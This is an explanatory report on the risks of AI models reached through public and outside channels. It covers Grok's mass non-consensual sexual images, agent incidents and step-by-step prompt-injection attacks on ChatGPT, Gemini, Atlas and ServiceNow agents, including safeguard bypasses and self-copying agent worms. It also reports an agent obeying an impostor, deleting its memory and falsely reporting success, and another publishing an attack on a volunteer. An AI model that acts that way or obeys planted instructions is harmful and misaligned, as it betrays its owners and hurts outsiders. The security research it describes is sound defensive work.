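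The posts also affected Grok's later answers. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed Grok's instructions again to stop this. A model that searches the internet can find its own worst public answers and treat them as information about itself, which is much less likely with private replies.

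### The image abuse of early 2026

In late December 2025, users discovered they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to remove the person's clothes or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the altered picture in the same public thread. According to an analysis by the detection company Copyleaks, cited in Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, the trend may have begun with adult performers who requested pictures of themselves for marketing. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who had given no sign of consent.

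Interest in Grok's image generation jumped on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is about 340 images a minute, too many for a team of moderators to inspect before publication.

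Three organisations analysed what the images showed:

| Who analysed the images | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of posts most likely showed sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million across the nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children |
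| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% of the images of people showed minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The percentages differ partly because the organisations used different dates and definitions. None of them could establish consent from an image, so they counted sexualised pictures rather than victims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the Center's estimate that about three million of the 4.6 million images in its period were sexualised, and that 23,338 of those showed children. The sample contained only 101 sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

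Sites for making sexual fakes existed before Grok. One of the largest forums, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at the peak of its popularity in 2023, but people had to seek it out. Grok required no special software and delivered the result to the victim's own followers.

### What the company said and changed

xAI gave no detailed technical explanation comparable to the one from July. A widely quoted apology blamed a failure in safeguards, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had generated it because a user asked for one. A chatbot's account of why it failed isn't evidence of the cause, and it isn't a statement by the company either.

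Musk and X put the responsibility on users and warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded similarly in November 2026 after Virginia and Oregon sued. It said it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, HeadTopics' copy of an Associated Press report.

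That explanation is incomplete, because although users chose to make the requests, Grok carried them out and posted the results. One source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok, and three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving in the weeks before the surge. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the standing instructions told Grok to assume good intent. The states still have to prove their case, but the company could have foreseen that some strangers on a huge public platform would ask for such pictures.

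On 8 January, X introduced its first restriction, limiting image creation through Grok on the platform to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying for an account doesn't show that the person in a photograph has consented. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for anyone. X also blocked users from generating such pictures on X in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

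Conger and colleagues found that the public account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In early February, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and still obtained sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the subjects didn't consent. The Irish Examiner's version of the investigation, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, adds that the public account no longer produced such images in the same numbers.

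The changes worked best on the most visible part of the problem. They were worthwhile because Grok no longer humiliated people in front of their followers on the same scale. But someone could still make a picture in private and post it themselves.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a provider can scan a photograph for children and make the model more cautious if any appear. He acknowledged that such checks slow the service, use computing power and sometimes block innocent requests. These drawbacks are easier to justify on a public account than almost anywhere else. Someone who requests a picture on X can wait a few more seconds, unlike a caller on the phone.

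### When the person harmed isn't in the conversation

Even in a chat closed to outsiders, a bad answer can do serious harm. Bad medical advice, for example, can kill someone. But the user has some control over the exchange and can challenge the answer or close the page.

The women in Grok's pictures had no such control. They hadn't opened a conversation, and could only ask for the pictures to be removed after other people had seen them. Removal also worked poorly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that pictures from deleted posts could still be opened at their direct web addresses.

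An agent can reach outsiders without a social network of its own. After the two-week study, Shapira used the impersonation trick again. Posing as "Chris", she told Ash that a fictional person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its full list of contacts, and within minutes worried participants were sending her questions. If the accused person had been real, correcting the lie would have meant reaching everyone who had read it or passed it on.

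Sometimes an agent attacks someone without a stranger asking it to. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes how a volunteer on the Matplotlib software project rejected code proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Nobody had come forward as the agent's operator when The Decoder reported the incident, so the volunteer didn't know whom to hold responsible.

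Safety testers will miss these harms if they check only whether an answer is suitable for the user. For a public or shared channel, they also have to consider the people the answer describes and anyone who will see it. The same edited photograph could be acceptable in a private chat with the adult it shows but abusive in a public reply to a stranger.

### Children and people in crisis

Children were victims in the Grok scandal, but they can also message models themselves. A provider's own app can ask for a date of birth, estimate a user's age from their behaviour or let a parent link an account. An ordinary Discord bot normally receives a name and a user ID but no age. A phone agent receives a number and a voice, and guessing age from a voice is unreliable. Discord and WhatsApp generally require users to be at least 13, but that still admits many teenagers, and younger children can lie about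 their age.

The people who messaged the agents in Shapira's study were AI researchers, and the Grok analyses counted pictures, so neither measures how often vulnerable people contact a model through an outside channel. But there is a clear gap in protection, since a restaurant may give its phone agent careful instructions about bookings and none about how to respond to a caller who says they want to die.

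The model may still respond well because its training applies in every channel, but the safeguards a provider builds around it may not. For example, ChatGPT's voice mode can show sources of help on the screen, but a phone line has no screen. A WhatsApp reply can contain a helpline number, but the model needs to know which country the person is in. In a group chat, even a kind reply can draw attention to something the person already regrets sharing, so it is usually better to continue in private if the channel allows.

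A model's concern for people in distress can also conflict with security. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher named Alex told Ash that it had violated his privacy by naming him in a public post. The complaint was fair, but Alex rejected each remedy and demanded a larger one until Ash had deleted names from its memory, shown him an internal document and agreed to leave the server. Ash also tried to stop answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The pressure ended only when Chris told Ash that it could stay.

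A model should stay warm towards upset strangers, even though one of them might be manipulating it. It can offer sympathy, correct a mistake and suggest where to find help without giving the person access to the owner's files. Distress should affect how the model talks to someone, while the gateway keeps that person's permissions the same.

An owner who accepts messages only from approved senders avoids most of these problems, but the gateway will also block a message from a stranger in danger. That is acceptable for a private assistant, which nobody should depend on in an emergency. A school or clinic that invites the public to write needs staff who can take over from the model and a plan for messages that arrive overnight.

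## How do hostile instructions arrive through messages and connected accounts?

An agent can follow a stranger's instructions even if only its owner can message it. The stranger puts the instructions in an email to the owner, a comment on a public post or a support ticket, and the agent reads them later while doing a task for the owner. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

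### Why a model can't reliably tell data from orders

An ordinary email program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything, because its programmers kept commands separate from the contents of messages. A language model receives both in one stream of text, so it has to work out from the wording and context which parts to act on.

A rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because the owner may tell the agent, "Do what Maria asks in her message." The agent has to judge which instructions its owner would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that sways this judgement. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that plants a forged email thread in which the owner seems to have approved the release of confidential records. The agent infers that it has permission and sends them.

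OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully solved" (quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, 2026).

### From a planted email to leaked data

Radware's *ZombieAgent* gives one of the clearest accounts of a complete attack. Radware, a security company, tested ChatGPT's connectors, which OpenAI now calls apps. The attack went like this:

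1. The attacker sends the victim an email with instructions in it. A person may not see them, for example because the text is white on a white background, but the model reads them like any other words.
2. Later, the victim asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, such as summarise the day's messages.
3. ChatGPT goes through the inbox, reaches the attacker's email and treats the instructions as part of the job.
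4. It finds the private information that the attacker wants and passes it to the attacker's server by opening web links.

The victim makes a normal request and doesn't click on anything. The data leaves from OpenAI's servers before the victim sees any of the content, so security software on the victim's computer has nothing to detect.

OpenAI had already patched ShadowLeak, an earlier Radware attack that also used a planted email to take data from Gmail, in early August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). To stop attacks that attached stolen data to a web address, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering the links it opened. Less than two months after the ShadowLeak patch, Radware reported a way to leak data through links that ChatGPT opened exactly as written. The rule had stopped one technique, but ChatGPT could still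 read private mail and contact an outside server in the same task.

Radware also made the attack persistent. If the victim shared a planted file with ChatGPT, the file's instructions could enter the chatbot's long-term memory and take effect in every later conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected account, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then access the account. In one demonstration, which involved no data theft, the researchers changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave misleading health advice as a result.

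### Phone notifications that Gemini read aloud

Google's Gemini assistant can read out the notifications on an Android phone, so anyone who can make a notification appear there, by WhatsApp, Slack or text message, can give the model text to process. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this to change what Gemini told its user, for example by having it announce a fake message from the user's manager. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because the planted text could tell Gemini to take one from a genuine notification. People are most likely to have notifications read to them when they can't look at the screen, such as while driving, so they would have little chance to notice.

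Getting Gemini to take an action was harder, because Google had added checks since SafeBreach's earlier research, which hijacked the assistant through calendar invitations. SafeBreach's researcher concluded from trial and error that Google compared the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest question. For example, a plain "yes" could open a smart window only if Gemini had just asked about opening it.

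The new attack made Gemini ask two questions at once. The user understood a harmless one, while the question about the window was in a form the user would miss but the software would record. When the user said "yes" to the first, Google's check counted it as consent to the second. SafeBreach used the method to control home devices, save a false fact in Gemini's memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages.

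The attack shows that an attacker can exploit spoken confirmation when the system records something different from what the user hears. A screen that named the pending action would make this harder, but it would be less useful to a driver.

### A browser agent and every WhatsApp contact

Atlas was OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. When it came out in October 2025, Simon Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch everything the agent did (Fortune, 2025). The security company Zenity chose to attack Atlas because it seemed the hardest target of its kind. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two successful attacks.

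In the first, the researchers put a comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment sent Atlas to the researchers' website. Instructions there led it to open WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, and send every contact a phishing message. The message came from the user's account, so each recipient would see it as coming from somebody they knew.

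Browsers have long used the *same-origin policy* to stop one website from interfering with another. For example, it stops a malicious page from reading the Gmail account open in the next tab. An agent can bypass the policy without violating it, because it moves between tabs as the user does and can access every account the user is logged in to. A malicious page can therefore reach the user's WhatsApp account indirectly, by getting the agent to open it.

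Most of Atlas's defences depended on judging whether something looked suspicious. One filter examined the page, another looked for prompt injection, and a third checked whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. A standing instruction also required the agent to confirm before sending a message. Zenity got past all four, partly because the page filter examined only the part of the page on screen and the injection filter worked best in English. Atlas's display marked WhatsApp as sensitive throughout, but the agent still sent the messages.

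In the second attack, Atlas filled a basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attackers', but its code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. After trying for several days to get past this block, the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

Zenity argues that only fixed limits in code should count as boundaries. Its evidence supports this, since the defences that could be overcome by persuasion failed, while the one written in code held. But the purchase still went through, because a limit on one agent does not stop another agent from doing the same thing. Amazon's assistant could not detect that its customer was a hijacked browser.

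### A path between two ChatGPT accounts

Check Point Research found a way for data to pass between strangers' ChatGPT sessions. ChatGPT runs code in a *container*, a workspace closed off from other users' containers. But all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to an item in this service and any other container could read it.

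An attacker could leave a task on it, but the victim's ChatGPT first needed an instruction to look there. According to eSecurity Planet, that instruction could come from a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation they opened or a custom version of ChatGPT that somebody else had built. After that, one ordinary question from the victim was enough to trigger the attack. In the same turn as its answer, ChatGPT fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it for the attacker to collect. According to medianet's German-language report *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside the answer, which the system logged after ChatGPT had read the data.

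Unlike a planted email, this attack worked only if the victim opened or pasted something from outside. It combined two separate weaknesses. The shared noticeboard was an ordinary engineering fault that OpenAI could remove completely, but the familiar problem of the model's readiness to follow planted instructions remained.

### The ticket that recruited other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and internal records. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide up a task, which is useful when one agent reads tickets and another can edit them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, a security company, had devised an attack that uses this cooperation.

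AppOmni's Aaron Costello tested ServiceNow's AI agents with the platform's protection against prompt injection turned on. He created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and as that user he filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions and passed the work to a more powerful agent, which opened a restricted ticket and copied its contents into Costello's, where he could read them. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights or emailed records out of the company.

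The attack worked because the agents, by default, act with the permissions of the person who started the task. The administrator started this one, but the instructions came from a user with almost no permissions. A gateway that checked the administrator's identity would not have detected the attack.

ServiceNow told Costello the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company has a point, because customers are paying for cooperation between agents, and an administrator can separate the agents or require approval for their actions. But Costello's proposal that customers should have to switch the feature on seems reasonable. AppOmni found that agents on the same channel join one team automatically, often without anyone realising,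 and people are unlikely to secure a connection they don't know exists.

### What the vendors fixed

| Route in | Who found it | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Email read by ChatGPT | Radware, which reported it on 26 September 2025 | OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025 |
| Notifications read by Gemini | SafeBreach, which reported it on 17 August 2025 | Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had blocked the attacks |
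| Web page read by Atlas | Zenity, which reported it on 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February and strengthened its protections, but Zenity says there is no patch |
| Shared service behind ChatGPT | Check Point Research, which published it on 8 September 2026 | OpenAI took the service out of use |
| Ticket read by ServiceNow agents | AppOmni | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and warned customers |

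The first two fixes took about three months each, so some of the best-known demonstrations of 2026 concern flaws that the vendors had fixed in 2025. All the researchers work for security companies, which have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases, but the vendors didn't dispute that the attacks worked. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of anyone using the Gemini flaw outside their tests.

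The fixes also differ in how long they are likely to last. After ZombieAgent, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them, according to Particle News. Ordinary code can enforce that rule whatever the email contains. Google's classifier filters text by whether it looks hostile, so instructions disguised in a new way may get past it, as happened with the filters in Atlas.

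OpenAI says its stronger protections for the Atlas browser now also cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. The company had scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026, in favour of a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and browsing in its desktop app. Like Atlas, these replacements let a model read web pages and act on them. Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies, and considered Atlas the best protected.

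### How often do planted instructions work?

To measure how often attacks succeed, rather than just show that they can, Chen and colleagues built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and let an automated attacker look for weaknesses. For each of the benchmark's 3,876 attack tasks, a program checks whether the harm happened, for instance whether money left the account. Some agents carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards, so a test based only on the reply would have counted those cases as safe.

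When someone other than the user planted the instructions, agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit did worst, with an attack success rate of 55.7%. Even Claude Code, the most robust agent in the study, had a rate above 25%. Email, messaging and calendar services were more vulnerable than payment and shopping services, where agents often ignored even obvious injections. However, an inbox may well contain the information a thief needs to get at the user's money.

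Hostile instructions worked more often in the agents' tools and *skills*, which are add-on guides to particular jobs, than in an email or a web page. The agents apparently treated outside content with some suspicion and their own tools and skills with much less. Attacks that combined several sources were especially effective. In one example, the attacker split the instructions between an email, a Slack message and a calendar note. Each looked like a routine errand, but together they led the agent to change an emergency contact to the attacker and then send the new contact a payment.

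Chen and colleagues refined each attack against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed the attacks for quality, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. A careless spammer would succeed much less often. But someone with a valuable target and plenty of time could refine attacks the same way, so the results are a fair warning for a company whose agent handles confidential mail. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

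Even a very low success rate for these attacks can be too high. If a model obeys planted instructions in 0.5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed about five times on average, and has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A better-than-even chance takes only 139 attempts. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough to empty an inbox.

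Real attempts aren't independent, because an email that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others. This mostly helps the attacker, who can open an account, test messages until one works and then send only that one. Radware reported a 100% success rate for a refined form of its attack. An average success rate across many attacks can therefore make a product look safer than it is against the best known attack. The average is useful for comparing models, but an owner also needs to know what the agent could do if an attack succeeds.

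### What agents read on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, laid out like the discussion site Reddit. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the agents then post and reply. Agents on the site routinely read text from thousands of strangers, so it is a natural place to look for planted instructions.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts made by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and people checked a sample of about 400. A security expert also reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious.

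| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Benign | 81.72% |
| Manipulative, such as fear appeals or demands for obedience | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults or hate speech | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords | 1.48% |
| Harmful but not assigned to a type | 0.22% |

The headline result, that 18.28% of posts were harmful, may overstate the danger. Most of those posts were classed as manipulative, the category where reviewers most often disagreed with the model, and 10a Labs warns that this category may include too much. A rude or pushy post also poses little threat to an agent's owner. The 1.48% matter more for security because they include instructions to run commands on the owner's computer, send its internet traffic through a stranger's server or install untrusted skills.

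Although only 1.48% of posts were malicious, an agent that read 100 posts at random would have a 77% chance of encountering at least one. It couldn't avoid them by staying out of suspicious discussions, because harmful posts appeared within ordinary discussions of trading, tools and automation.

The study counted posts but not how many agents obeyed them, so it measures exposure rather than damage. It also can't show that agents were attacking one another, because people could post through agent accounts. Two spam campaigns produced thousands of messages in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. It makes little difference to the owner of an agent that reads the site whether a person or a program wrote the instruction.

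### Messages that copy themselves

An agent that reads messages can often send them too, so a planted instruction can include an order to pass it on. ZombieAgent had a simple form of this, in which ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and the attacker's server emailed the same trap to each of them. Taking that server offline would have stopped the spread. A true message *worm*, a program that spreads by itself, would need no server because each agent would send out the next copy.

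Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built such a worm in a laboratory. They tested three open-source agent frameworks that keep notes in files, run on a schedule and post to shared channels. The planted text first gets an agent to copy or paraphrase it into one of those files. At the next scheduled run, the agent reads the file as part of its own notes and posts a message that passes the instruction to other agents, which store it in turn. The text has to survive being summarised and reworded along the way, so the researchers used language models to find versions that did.

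The worm made three hops, crossing from one framework to another, and no person had to act after the first message. In the laboratory, it also stole data and got agents with few permissions to obtain help from more powerful ones. Zha and Wang found 31 places across the three frameworks where planted text could persist. Text that reached the model as part of a user's turn worked better than text among its standing instructions, but they report this only as "high" versus "lower" and have postponed the detailed figures. They also withheld the frameworks' names while the maintainers work on fixes, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking how typical the three are.

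On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. This happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effect outside them, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such text.

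A worm that spread three hops in a laboratory would cause an outbreak outside it only if, as with a disease, each affected agent went on to affect more than one new agent on average. Suppose each affected agent emails 100 contacts, ten of them have an agent that reads their mail, and 5% of those agents obey and pass the message on. Each affected agent then affects half a new one on average, and the worm dies out after affecting about two agents for each one the attacker started with, including that first one. If 25% obeyed, each would affect 2.5 more, and the worm would spread until people blocked it or it ran out of agents. Neither laboratory result gives these numbers for real users, who have different agents, different settings and many contacts with no agent at all.

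Protecting one inbox against a determined attacker requires a failure rate very close to zero. An outbreak is easier to stop, because it dies out if each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average, and moderate resistance can achieve that. But the spread depends on how many people use such agents as well as on how often the agents follow hostile instructions, so a model that is safe enough when one contact in ten has an agent might not be when eight in ten do.

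The self-spreading attacks that did damage in 2026 took other routes. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of malware in May and June that spread through shared software packages. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages. The malware used the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, so agents played a part, but it didn't depend on one agent persuading another. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a different kind of attack, which Symantec caught with a decoy system. A malicious agent searched the internet for exposed AI models, took them over and used them to look for more. Symantec's report doesn't give the number of victims.

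Planted instructions have also turned up on a real customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The security company Forever Security found a file in the downloads folder that looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and hand over login tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it with both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. It couldn't determine how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website put it in the folder without the customer clicking on anything.

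## Who can still see what the model does, and who can stop it?

Forever Security couldn't trace its planted file. Anyone investigating a model that works through outside channels is likely to have similar trouble, because several companies each hold part of the record. When people use the model in its provider's own chat, the provider holds nearly all of the record.

### A sofa goes to the wrong address

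Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers on WhatsApp. The shop runs the gateway on a rented server and pays a provider for the model. A thief who has found a customer's order confirmation in a recycling bin writes, "I've moved. Please send order 4471 to 14 Mill Lane."

WhatsApp delivers the message encrypted. The gateway decrypts it, adds the shop's standing instructions and sends the text to the provider. The model requests a change of address, the gateway passes the request to the shop's delivery system, and the agent sends the thief a confirmation. A week later, the real customer asks why the sofa hasn't arrived.

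| Who | What they can see | What they can't see | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging platform (WhatsApp) | Which accounts are in contact, and when | The words, the model's requests and the changed order | Account and usage records, but no readable text |
| Owner (the shop) | The phone number, the messages, the model's requests and the delivery system's replies | Who is holding the phone | Whatever it chooses to log |
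| Provider | The text that the gateway sends, including any tool results | The phone number, unless the gateway includes it, and where the sofa ends up | Often 30 days of text, depending on the contract |
| Customer (here, the thief) | Their own messages and the agent's replies | Which tools and companies were involved | The chat on their phone |

A filter at the provider wouldn't flag this request, since people move house all the time. The warning sign was that the phone number didn't match the order. WhatsApp had the number but couldn't read the message, and the provider could read the message but may never have received the number. Only the shop had both, so only the shop could have caught the thief, and only if its software checked the number against the order. The provider won't learn of the theft unless the shop reports it.

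The provider also learns about actions second-hand. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several tools that run in the customer's environment, including the one for running commands. If the delivery system reports success and then fails, the provider's record still shows a success. An agent can also wrongly report success, as Ash did when it announced that the secret was gone.

### Why the provider sees less

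In its own app, a provider deals with each user's account, but a shop's gateway normally sends every customer's messages through the shop's account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which can be a code that means nothing outside the shop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the identifier allows the company to act against one abusive end user without punishing everyone else who uses the same business. The identifier is optional, and if the shop leaves it out, OpenAI may have to either tolerate one abuser or cut off the whole shop.

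WhatsApp uses *end-to-end encryption*, which means only the devices at each end can read a message. Unlike Discord and Slack, which can read what passes through them, WhatsApp can't scan the text for scams and depends heavily on account behaviour and users' reports. But the gateway counts as one of the ends. It decrypts the message and forwards it, so a customer may be wrong to assume that a WhatsApp chat with a shop is as private as one with a friend.

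By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse by customers of its *API*, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of its safety classifiers. Some businesses have a *zero data retention* contract, which needs OpenAI's approval and keeps the content of prompts and responses out of the logs. Automated checks can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody at OpenAI can read it afterwards. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

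Zero-data-retention contracts have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results and may hold the text of flagged sessions for up to two years. On some cloud services, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company handles the data for Anthropic's models, so a shop needs to know whose rules apply as well as which model it is using.

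A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. If they can be downloaded, anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and may not need an outside provider. This is excellent for confidentiality, but the model runs without outside filters unless the owner installs some, and only the owner has records of what it wrote.

When an agent uses models from different companies, the record of what it did is split between them. A phone agent might use GPT-Live to talk and another company's model to reason. Each provider would then hold part of the exchange and delete it on its own schedule. Someone investigating why the agent booked the wrong day would need both parts, plus the booking system's record.

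A shop that keeps only transcripts of its calls can't check later whether a caller said "fifteen" or "fifty". OpenAI's retention rules can produce this result by default in a cascade. Its transcription service keeps no abuse log, while its text models and text-to-speech service keep logs for up to 30 days, so OpenAI may hold the words without the recording they came from. The shop has a good reason to delete the recording, because someone could use it to identify the caller or clone their voice. But it should make that choice deliberately, since it can't get the audio back.

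### A log that the agent can't edit

An *audit log* is a record of who did what and when, which someone can check later. The owner's log matters most because only the owner can see the whole route. In the sofa example, it would need to include the phone number, the original message, the model's request, the delivery system's reply and the time of each. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, as Ash's case showed.

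The log should also be stored where the agent can't write to it. Ash deleted its own memory files at an impostor's request, and an agent with the same access to its log could erase the evidence as well.

Providers' records help but may not last long enough. OpenAI gives large organisations access to compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. If the sofa's real owner complained on day 35, the logs would be gone unless the shop had already downloaded them. Anthropic keeps its comparable feed of account activity for six years. Some laws set requirements for logs, but a shop also has a practical reason to keep one, because without one it can't tell a thief from a confused customer or a faulty agent.

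A detailed log also contains customers' phone numbers, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to restrict who can read it and delete old entries to limit what a thief could steal.

### Safeguards that stay behind in the app

Even when a provider can read every word, a model reached through the API may lack protections that people associate with its name. For example, Claude shows a banner directing voters to TurboVote, a service with official voting information, according to *AI Election Policy* (2026), in which Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar compared companies' policies before the American midterms. Because the banner is part of the interface, a WhatsApp bot built on Claude would presumably send the answer without it, unless the bot's owner added something similar.

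NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test in which this difference became a point of dispute. In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. About 14% of the answers on how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, and about 6% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude had the highest error rate on these questions, at one in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, it gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

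Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had run part of its research through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's API answers against those on the website and found them comparable.

Both could be right. A banner above a wrong deadline can lead the voter to the correct one, but the answer is still wrong, and a comparison of the answers alone might not count the banner. NPR doesn't give the size of the nonprofit's comparison, so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Anthropic's defence fails if the website's answers really are as bad. If they are better, people who use Claude through another company's product get worse answers because their version lacks the safeguards.

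The same dispute arose over an earlier test. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reported that experts and election officials had queried five models through their APIs and judged more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP noted that this wasn't exactly how the public used chatbots, but by late 2026 many people do use models through APIs, often without knowing which model is answering. The owner of a public bot should test the bot itself, with its own instructions and channel, regardless of how the provider's app scores.

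OpenAI treats its app and its API differently too. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 first in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, because "API deployments require different safeguards". The next day it added a description of those safeguards to the system card. Besides the safety identifier, the card describes arrangements with API customers whose users do a lot of cybersecurity work. OpenAI either preserves content from these customers that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, or exchanges information about threats with the customers. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can find out who is misusing the model without another company's help.

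API customers can also change when the model asks for confirmation. OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to follow OpenAI's own policy on high-risk actions as well as a confirmation policy that the developer can adjust. This is sensible because a warehouse and a bank need different rules. But even if ChatGPT is cautious, a shop's agent built on the same model may not ask before changing an order. OpenAI also runs live checks on speech in ChatGPT, while developers have to build their own.

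Small differences in set-up can prevent even expert testers from checking a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

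### The case for being watched less

Many users are attracted by the same loss of observation that has so far looked like a defect. People write to models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and if no record is kept, none can leak or turn up in a court case.

Companies also have legal reasons. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and describes their objections in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many must follow rules on who may read privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read them. If an outside company stores the data, customers also have to notify clients, sign new contracts and audit another supplier.

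*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, for how long, and what the company will do with it. That is a fair minimum, but a customer messaging a shop on WhatsApp would struggle to find this out. They would have to ask the messaging platform, the shop, the company that rents out the server, the model's provider and the maker of the delivery system, and they probably don't know that most of these are involved.

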